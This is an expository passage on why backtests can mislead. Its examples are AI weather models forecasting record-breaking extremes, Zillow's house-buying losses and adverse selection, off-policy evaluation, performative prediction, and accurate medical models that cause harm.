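Weather forecasters can test their models under better conditions than anyone in the earlier cases. They can score every forecast within days, at about a million points on a grid that covers the whole planet. Their forecasts don't affect the weather, whereas a popular trading strategy changes the market it trades in. Air also responds to heat and pressure just as it did in 1979, while Google redesigns its search engine and viruses mutate. A warming climate changes how often each kind of weather occurs but not the physical laws that turn today's weather into tomorrow's, so the change is mainly covariate shift.

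Weather centres also run their current models on past dates, which they call reforecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for example, reruns its current model from the same calendar dates in each of the past 20 years. This gives the current version a long record with many cases. The COVID-19 teams, who kept revising their models, had no such record. Before a new version replaces the old one, ECMWF also runs both for months on the same incoming observations, which rules out hindsight.

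Even decades of reforecasts contain few examples of the most dangerous weather, and none of weather more extreme than any on record. This matters more for AI weather models, which learn only from examples, than for physics-based models, which use equations that still apply to record-breaking weather. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about how well AI models forecast weather more extreme than the examples they learned from.

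### Training on a reconstruction of past weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather. ERA5 combines past observations with one fixed version of ECMWF's physics-based model, which fills in the places that nobody measured. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the design that most of the AI models share. A neural network *f* takes the state of the atmosphere *x* at time *t* and estimates the state a short time later:

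$$x(t+\Delta t) = f_\theta\big(x(t)\big)$$

The step Δ*t* is usually 6 to 24 hours. Training adjusts the parameters θ until the estimates match ERA5 as closely as possible over about 40 years of data. For a ten-day forecast, the network repeatedly takes its last output as its next input. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a leading physics-based model.

Developers then run an out-of-time test, which means testing the network on years they held back. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on data from 1979 to 2017, for example, so researchers can test it on 2018 or 2020. In these tests, AI models have often had lower average error than the best physics-based forecasts.

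The test has a small look-ahead problem because ERA5 uses observations made after the moment it describes. At midnight and noon Universal Time, it includes observations from up to nine hours later, while ECMWF's live forecasts include only those from up to three hours later (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). An AI model that starts from ERA5 therefore gets up to six extra hours of observations. Versions built for daily use avoid this by starting from ECMWF's operational analysis, its live estimate of the current weather.

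A larger problem is that a global average is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare events. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in climate simulations. A model could get every cyclone badly wrong and still have an excellent global score.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

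One way to test a model beyond its experience is to take some of that experience away. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that gives a single forecast instead of a range:

1. They took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and deleted every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data.
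2. As a control, they made a second training set by deleting a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms.
3. They trained the network five times on each set, and five times on the full data.
4. They tested all the versions on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

Hurricane Lee, one of the 20 storms, strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Results for the other storms were similar. When Sun and colleagues started the version trained without strong storms from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it forecast that the storm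 would weaken.

On ordinary weather around the world, however, all three versions scored about the same, so no one could have used the global scores alone to identify the version that would miss every Category 5 storm. The control also shows that this failure came from leaving storms out of the data, not from having less data.

The experiment also suggests that strong storms elsewhere can help a model forecast those in a given region, but only if they are of the same kind. The reduced data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa, and these didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts and not from condensing water vapour. But a version trained without strong storms in the western Pacific, and with strong tropical cyclones from another ocean, forecast that all 13 western Pacific test storms would intensify. For three of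 them, it did about as well as the full version.

A storm can be unusual in its path as well as its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

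### A colder and a warmer climate

In an earlier study, *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested a milder but more widespread change. They ran Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and an early version of ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS. They made a ten-day forecast from every day of three years: 2023; 1955, which was about 1.4°C colder; and 2049 in a climate simulation, which was about 1.5°C warmer than 2023.

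The forecasts were skilful for all three years. Errors for 2049 were comparable to those for 2023, and errors for 1955 were somewhat larger. Rackow and colleagues take this as a sign that the processes behind day-to-day weather don't change much as the climate warms, which supports the view that weather is a favourable case for backtesting.

But some forecasts drifted towards the climate of the training data. Over ten days in 2049, the global average temperature fell by about 0.4°C in AIFS's forecasts and 0.7°C in Pangu-Weather's. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also cooled by 0.3°C in 2023, so the warmer climate explains only part of its drift. GraphCast's global average stayed level because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. All three models forecast temperatures that were much too cold over the Weddell Sea, near Antarctica. Sea ice there had melted in the simulation,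 and none of the models received information about sea ice. The laws of physics stay the same, but they relate the complete state of the atmosphere, ocean and ice to what follows. A model that receives only part of that state can therefore face concept shift, like the lender whose form left out house prices.

The test may have overstated the skill of AIFS and GraphCast, because both were trained partly on data from the same ECMWF physics-based model that simulated the atmosphere of 2049.

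### The records of 2020

Zhang and colleagues studied record-breaking weather rather than averages. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each land point outside Antarctica in each calendar month. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke those records, which gave 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. These cases are far from independent, because a single heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points for days.

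One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, then ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. Over the whole test year, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three AI models were better on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES beat all three at almost every range, and it also did better than them in 2018.

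The AI models forecast too few records, and the records they did forecast were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. This pattern was much weaker in HRES. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected that newer AI models that forecast a range of outcomes would probably share the problem because they train on the same history.

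### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting cases because their outcomes were extreme could also produce that straight line, since even a perfect forecast will look too mild in such cases.

Let *y* be the difference between today's temperature and the average for the date. Suppose *y* = *s* + *e*, where *s* is the part a forecaster can predict and *e* is the part nobody can. The two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. The best possible forecast of the average outcome is then *s*. On days when this forecast is 2 degrees, the outcome averages 2 degrees.

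Now consider only the days when the outcome was 4 degrees. Since *s* and *e* behave identically, each contributed 2 degrees on average. The perfect forecast therefore averaged 2 on those days and was 2 degrees too low. On days when the outcome was 8, it was 4 degrees too low. In general, the average shortfall is

$$E[\,y-s \mid y\,] = y\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of *s* and *e*. The shortfall grows in a straight line with the outcome, though the forecast has no ceiling at all. It arises because an extreme day usually needs some bad luck on top of what was predictable, and selecting extreme days selects the bad luck.

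*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster, which rewards those who always predict one. Honest forecasters then have to choose between making good forecasts and having a good reputation. Many AI models have a similar problem because they are trained to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome.

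The dilemma can explain why the AI models' errors grew with the size of the record, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, not the average of many. In the worked case, a perfect simulation of this kind would give *s* plus a new random part unrelated to the real *e*. On days when the outcome was 4, its forecasts would also average 2, with more scatter. The smaller shortfall of HRES must therefore have another cause. HRES could have better information about extremes or forecast them too readily, or the data used to score it could favour it.

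To check for the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues kept only cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This removes the problem because the outcome plays no part in the selection. HRES still had smaller errors. The researchers also compared how well each model separated record days from other days, which takes false alarms into account, and HRES again did better.

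### Scoring the false alarms as well

A better approach is to keep all the days and change the score. For a forecast of a full range of temperatures, the usual proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold: the chance of more than 20°C, of more than 21°C, and so on. The threshold-weighted version counts only thresholds above a limit *t*, such as the old record:

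$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{t}^{\infty}\big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big]^2\,dz$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than *z*, and the term in bold is 1 if the outcome was no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Researchers set *t* from historical data before looking at the outcomes, so a forecaster can't improve their average score by exaggerating.

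Suppose the record is 40°C, and each day has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and otherwise stays below 40°C. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of 42°C every day, while an alarmist gives 90%. Over ten days with one record, they score as follows:

| Forecaster | Record day | Each other day | Average of all ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (10%) | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Alarmist (90%) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.46 |

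On the record day alone, the alarmist looks far better. Over all ten days, the honest forecaster wins easily.

Much of the dispute over single-forecast models depends on the choice of score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests HRES and the operational versions of three AI models on the records of 2022, all against the same data. The team includes the lead author of the study of 2020 records and one of the people who described the forecaster's dilemma. HRES tended to win when they scored only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally won under weighted scores. The AI models forecast too few extremes, so most of their penalty came from misses, whereas HRES forecast more and most of its penalty came from false alarms. This suggests that HRES did well on observed records partly because it forecasts extremes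 readily.

However, weighted scores could favour cautious forecasts, because the weighted version of squared error for single-number forecasts penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues also found that the models differed mainly in miscalibration, which a weather service can often correct statistically, rather than in how well they distinguished extreme cases from others. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same statistical correction to every model and finds that AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, then give the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. But the correction is fitted to the same data it is scored on, so these results show the best the forecasts could achieve.

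### AI ensembles and the heat records of 2022

A weather service can run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent different ways the weather could develop, and estimate the chance of record-breaking weather from the share of forecasts that predict it. ECMWF has long done this with its physics-based model. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, and in October 2026 two groups tested them on record-breaking weather.

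In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two operational Google models, WeatherNext 2 and an earlier one they call WeatherGen, with ECMWF's ensemble on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. They also tested ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019, since weather services rarely publish raw model output.

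| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The ranges in the first column cover different forecast lengths, and the other columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The raw ECMWF ensemble gave no warning of about four in ten records. On 19 July 2022, for example, London was hotter than every member of the ensemble had predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the actual one.

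The first column covers only records that happened, so false alarms don't lower a model's score. The corrected ECMWF ensemble does as well as the AI models there, but partly because it forecasts about 39% more records than occur. The Brier score includes those false alarms, and both AI models did clearly better on it.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) went further beyond past records. They tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind in 2022, and measured how far each new record exceeded the old one, in units of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. If there were a limit to how extreme the AI models' forecasts could be, their advantage should have shrunk as that margin grew.

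For heat, the four AI models' advantage over ECMWF grew as the threshold moved past the old record. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's with the threshold at the record, and 55% to 62% better with it two units beyond. For cold, their scores were 34% to 41% better at the old record, but the advantage shrank for three of the four models as the threshold moved further past it. All these advantages narrowed in longer forecasts, and ten days ahead the advantage at the old heat record was 2% to 10%.

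The largest figures rest on little direct evidence. Only 28 cases in 2022 broke a heat record by more than two units, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from days when no record fell. In WeatherNext 2's forecasts two days ahead, such days supplied about 99% of the improvement at the threshold of the old heat record, and its score on the actual records barely changed. For the most extreme heat, three of the four AI models did worse than ECMWF's ensemble when such heat occurred (WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse) and made up for it with fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms are valuable because people stop heeding warnings that keep proving wrong, but they don't show that a model gives better warnings of an unprecedented heatwave. For the most extreme cold, all four AI models did better than ECMWF's ensemble when such cold occurred.

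The results for wind were less favourable to the AI ensembles. Two days ahead, three of them were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble for winds at the old record. The fourth, a reduced version of Google's GenCast model, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, two of the first three were about 5% worse than ECMWF's for winds that broke the record by the largest margins.

### The choice of reference data

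Most points on the globe have no weather measurements, so all of these studies use either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis as their record of what the weather was. The operational analysis comes from a newer version of the model with a finer grid, and the two often differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

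Van Velthoven and colleagues reran a coarser version of the test on 2020 to see how much this matters. They kept the same forecasts and the same heat records, which they identified with ERA5, and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The table gives the typical error in °C two days ahead, calculated as the square root of the average squared error:

| Model | Measured against ERA5 | Measured against ECMWF's operational analysis |
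|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES is the worst of the four models in the first column and the best in the second. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of scoring each model against its own reference, which is ERA5 for these AI models and the operational analysis for HRES. This is meant to avoid penalizing a model for systematic differences between the two datasets, but it also means that the models' errors are measured against different targets. The choice of target also matters when HRES and an AI model both forecast a heat record. Van Velthoven and colleagues looked only at such cases and found that the AI models scored better when ERA5 was the target, while HRES scored better when the operational analysis was.

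The reference data can't explain all of the original study's results. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast, using the operational analysis for both. Google had adjusted that version on operational data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year and should have given GraphCast an advantage. HRES still did better on record-breaking weather, although the comparison covered only records that occurred.

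The AI ensembles' scores also depend on the reference data. Google adjusted WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen using the operational analysis, and both clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when Wessel and colleagues scored them against that analysis. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for forecasting records three days ahead. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but lost when scored against the operational analysis. An AI model partly learns the quirks of its training data, so it scores better when tested on the same kind of data.

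Thermometers offer a more independent check, though both datasets use their readings. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for records 10% better than ECMWF's three days ahead and 19% better half a day later. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. So the AI models kept their lead at real stations, but it was smaller, and they gave no warning of about half the records. (Part of this is because a forecast for a grid square can't capture every local difference within it.)

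### Cyclones in 2025

Cyclones are a harder test than heat because they are small, rare and changeable. Chalumeau and colleagues, some of whom work at the insurer AXA, tested AI ensembles on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each ensemble, they turned the members' predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's true location. They didn't use the average track because the average of two possible tracks may run where neither does.

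In 2025, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the study) gave more probability to the storm's true location than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare. The operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. WeatherNext 2 was also best at predicting where the wind would be strongest and the pressure lowest. The AI models' lead was smaller in the earlier years, when the storms were different and the models were trained only on ERA5. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 68% of those storms, and FourCastNet 3, a successor to the model in the deletion experiment, beat it on 58%.

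The AI models were less good at predicting cyclone strength. Both 2025 models generally underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. ERA5 is known to underestimate cyclone winds, and the AI models' winds stayed closer to ERA5 than to the operational analysis, even though the models were trained on both. The older ERA5 data could be the cause, though the comparison doesn't prove it. A town's decision to evacuate depends on both track and wind speed, so a better track forecast isn't enough to decide which model to trust.

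The storms in this test were also selected because they became hurricanes, so, as Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't show how often the models forecast cyclones that never form. Measuring that would require scoring forecasts for quiet periods as well.

### What remains disputed

AI ensembles did not show the earlier models' weakness on the heat records of 2022, contrary to expectation. It is less clear whether they can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be routine in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole world has many examples from Madrid. In the deletion experiment, this kind of transfer worked between oceans, but the model failed severely when strong storms were missing from the training data everywhere. Predicting a local record is therefore an easier test than predicting weather with no precedent anywhere. Wessel and colleagues accept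 that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation, and they suggest more experiments that retrain models without extreme events. Their test and that of Van Velthoven and colleagues cover the same single year, so the two are not independent confirmations.

Researchers also disagree about how much physics the models have learned. Chalumeau and colleagues found evidence of learned physics in the forecast cyclones, where wind and pressure were related almost as they are in ECMWF's analysis, even when the winds were too weak. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found evidence against it by training networks to run the weather backwards. One network gave useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days earlier, compared with 9.1 days ahead for its forward counterpart. Running the weather backwards this well should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the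 past, and physical equations run in reverse quickly become unstable.

The same models also lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. When they ran Pangu-Weather in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, disturbances grew in a way that was closer to physics-based models, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. A model can therefore be accurate partly because it departs from the physics, so high accuracy in a held-out year is weak evidence that it contains the physical laws it would need to forecast well in new conditions.

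In a simulated climate, researchers can check estimates of rare events against a known truth. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model on 100 years of output from a simple climate model. They used both models to estimate how often week-long heatwaves of a given severity hit France and the US Midwest. Compared with 50,000 summers simulated by the climate model, the AI model's estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that return every few decades, which its training data should have covered. Its short forecasts were still good enough to identify which simulations were heading for extreme heat. By concentrating the climate model's runs on those, the researchers got accurate estimates for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. A good score on forecasts a few weeks ahead would therefore not have revealed that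 the AI model was unreliable for the long-run frequency of extremes.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep running physics-based and AI models side by side. Most services have to run both anyway, because most AI models still rely on a physics-based system to turn the day's observations into a starting point.

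## Zillow Offers and decisions that change their own outcomes

A house-buying company's offers help determine which houses it ends up owning, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Zillow, which runs a property website in the United States, tested its house-buying plans on historical data and still lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

### How Zillow priced houses

Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value. According to Zillow's 2021 annual report (*Form 10-K*), half of the estimates for listed homes were within 2.65% of the sale price, and half of those for unlisted homes were within 7.26%. On a $400,000 house, those errors are $10,600 and about $29,000. The larger error is probably more relevant to a company that buys directly from owners.

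In 2018 Zillow began buying houses through a business called Zillow Offers. It paid cash, renovated each house and put it back on the market. Its pricing algorithms drew on the same data as the Zestimate, and staff analysts contributed to the offers. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports that in February 2021 Zillow announced a program in which algorithms generated the initial offer to the owner.

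The Zestimate's accuracy was weak evidence that this business would work, because Zillow also had to forecast what a house would sell for three to six months later. Chief executive Rich Barton told investors in November 2021 that the company had tested its ability to make these forecasts on historical data and in countless simulations (Zillow, 2021). Zillow aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the houses it sold, so an average error of 3% in its resale forecasts would have been too large.

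### The losses of 2021

US house prices rose sharply during the pandemic. At first this helped Zillow, which earned 5.76% more than break-even on the houses it sold in the second quarter of 2021. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow's inventory, nearly all of it houses, grew from $0.5 billion at the end of 2020 to $3.8 billion nine months later.

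On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had already agreed to buy. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the loss for the year at $880 million, and the average loss on a house at about $25,000 before interest.

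Barton blamed the forecasts, saying "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," as quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). The pandemic briefly froze the housing market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate, and Zillow's forecasts missed in both directions. Barton said the company could have called these events black swans, adjusted its models and carried on, but it would be naive to assume no more would come. He also mentioned a backlog of renovations and the capital a larger business would need. Zillow's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022) repeats the main reasons: too much risk and volatility, too low a return, and too few customers served.

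Some outside observers agreed that forecasting was the problem. Fortune (2021) noted that house prices are hard to forecast even a few months ahead, and that buying a house involves a lot of friction. HousingWire's *How Zillow's model crushed its iBuying business* points out that an iBuyer depends heavily on how fast prices rise. It can lose money even when prices are rising. If it expects a $400,000 house to gain 6% before resale and the house gains only 2%, the house sells for $16,000 less than expected.

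Investors who are suing Zillow give a different account. According to their complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), managers decided in 2021 that Zillow was missing its purchase targets because the model was pricing houses too low for the booming market. They allegedly responded with "Project Ketchup", in which staff raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay, and that many contractors then turned down work, which worsened the backlog. These details come from a court order that Zillow (2026) attached to a petition to the Supreme Court, which describes them as allegations, not findings. Real Estate News (2026) reports that Zillow is contesting the investors' right to sue as a class and argues that its admission about poor forecasts did not directly contradict its earlier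 statements. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

Both explanations could be true. Zillow forecast that its return on houses sold in the fourth quarter would be 11 to 13 percentage points lower than in the second. Even if staff had added the full 7% to every offer, that would directly explain only 7 of those points. But if the allegation is true, no backtest of the algorithm could have validated Zillow's purchases, because the algorithm no longer set the prices.

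### Owners choose which offers to accept

An algorithm with no average error can still lead a company to overpay. Suppose a company makes offers on 900 houses, each of which it could resell for $400,000, and a fee covers all its costs, so it breaks even if it pays exactly that. It offers whatever its algorithm estimates. Owners have a fair idea of what their houses are worth, so they mostly accept offers that are too high:

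| Error in the offer | Offers | Share accepted | Houses bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 too low | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| None | 300 | 8% | 24 |
| $20,000 too high | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 10% | 90 |

The average error is zero over the 900 offers, but the company overpays by $12,000, or 3%, on the average house it buys. A backtest on past sales would compare the estimates with the prices of all 900 houses and find no bias. It can't reveal the overpayment because those owners never received an offer from the company.

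Economists call this adverse selection. A company can measure the effect on its own purchases, and by 2021 Zillow had three years of them, but the size of the effect changes with the market. If the errors in the example double to $40,000, and owners now accept 1% of the low offers and 30% of the high ones, the company buys 117 houses and overpays by almost $30,000 on average. The average error over all offers is still zero. Purchases rise by 30%, which managers with a growth target could easily mistake for success.

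Lower offers would reduce the overpayment, but owners would still tend to accept the offers based on the largest overestimates. The company would also buy fewer houses, which would be a problem for a business like Zillow Offers, because Barton said it could be consistently profitable only at a large scale.

Adverse selection probably contributed to Zillow's losses, though nobody has published a measure of how much. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, so the homes it bought could have differed greatly from the homes it made offers on. But owners could also refuse low offers in the second quarter, when Zillow made money, so selection alone can't explain the sudden change. Rising prices may have hidden the effect of selection before the losses appeared. This explanation also doesn't require Zillow to have moved the market, the way the hedge funds seem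 to have done in August 2007. Its third-quarter purchases were less than 1% of US home sales.

### Outcomes of actions nobody took

Adverse selection is one case of a wider problem with backtesting decisions. Records don't show what would have happened if a different action had been taken. The lender in the earlier example knows how often its borrowers default but has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected, so it can't test a more generous rule by counting past defaults.

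Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new decision rule, or policy, would have performed from records that an old one produced. A standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which goes back to work on surveys by the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson in 1952. It requires that the old policy chose partly at random, with known probabilities. If *x* is the information about a case, *a* the action taken, *r* the result, μ the old policy and π the new one, the estimated average result of the new policy over *n* cases is

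$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Each record gets more weight if the new policy would take that action more often than the old one did.

Suppose a company has approached the owners of 500 new houses and 500 old ones. It made a high offer to 80% of the owners of new houses and 20% of the owners of old ones, chosen at random, and a low offer to the rest. It wants to know what would happen if it always made high offers. High offers earned an average of $2,000 per owner on new houses and lost $1,000 per owner on old ones, counting refusals as zero.

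A plain average over the 500 high offers gives a profit of $1,400 per owner, because 400 of them were for new houses. Inverse propensity weighting multiplies the results for new houses by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and those for old houses by 1/0.2 = 5. Low offers get a weight of zero because the new policy never makes them. The estimate is

$$\frac{1.25\times 400\times 2{,}000 \;+\; 5\times 100\times(-1{,}000)}{1{,}000}=500$$

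This answer is right if owners respond as before, because half of them would bring in $2,000 each and the other half would cost $1,000 each.

Suppose the company had never made a high offer on an old house. The weight for such an offer would be 1/0, with no records to apply it to. If the analyst ran the formula on the remaining records, old houses would count as earning nothing and the result would be $1,000, twice the true figure. If the company had made high offers on 1% of old houses, the estimate would depend on five records with a weight of 100 each, so one house with a cracked foundation could change it greatly.

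Many algorithms always take the same action in the same case, so their records say nothing about any other action. Long sequences of decisions are also difficult because the weights multiply. Ten decisions with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of 1,024. (Replaying old conversations with a new AI model raises a related problem, because the users' later messages were replies to the old model.)

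### When people respond to the policy

Inverse propensity weighting also assumes that people would react to an action under the new policy as they did under the old one. The economist Robert Lucas attacked this assumption in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments were using statistical models of the past to predict the effects of new economic policies. Lucas argued that the relations in those models depended on people's expectations, which would change with the policy. In simplified form,

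$$y=F\big(x,\theta(\lambda),\varepsilon\big)$$

where the outcome *y* depends on circumstances *x*, on how people respond θ, and on chance ε. The response θ depends in turn on the policy λ. Past data give an estimate of θ under the old policy, but the decision concerns the new one.

The best-known example is inflation. In past data, unemployment was often lower when inflation was higher. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and companies come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and most of the gain in employment disappears. Similarly, a company that becomes known for generous offers may attract more owners of houses with hidden faults.

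Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of the data when people act on a model with parameters θ (here the model's settings, not people's responses), and let ℓ be the error. A backtest of a new model measures the first quantity below, but the user needs the second, called the performative risk:

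$$E_{z\sim D(\theta_{old})}\big[\ell(z;\theta_{new})\big] \qquad\qquad E_{z\sim D(\theta_{new})}\big[\ell(z;\theta_{new})\big]$$

Suppose houses in one area would sell for $400,000 if nobody published an estimate, but buyers move their offers halfway towards any estimate they see. A website publishes $440,000, and buyers pay $420,000. The measured error is $20,000, although the estimate is $40,000 above what buyers would otherwise have paid. If the website retrains on those sales, it publishes $420,000, then $410,000, and gradually approaches $400,000. There the model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces no longer changes it. But if buyers overreact, and pay an extra $1.20 for every dollar the estimate is above $400,000, the estimates go from $440,000 to $448,000 to $457,600, and each round of retraining makes them worse. Perdomo and colleagues worked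 out general conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model.

A stable model can still be a bad one. If a lender rates a neighborhood as risky and charges its residents more, the higher payments can cause extra defaults that confirm the rating. A lower rate might have led to fewer defaults and an equally accurate forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example of retraining that converges on the model with the highest performative risk. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, where a platform reduces its errors by finding patterns in what people do, from steering, where it does so by pushing people towards what it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that some models can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test in a given class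 can tell from the truth. High accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't show that a model's influence is harmless.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a medical example of this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hypothetical hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

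The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients with each kind of tumor. The last column gives the model's AUC, the ranking measure on which chance scores 0.5:

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumors | Survivors, fast-growing tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's score improves because the two groups' chances of survival are now further apart. In their simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

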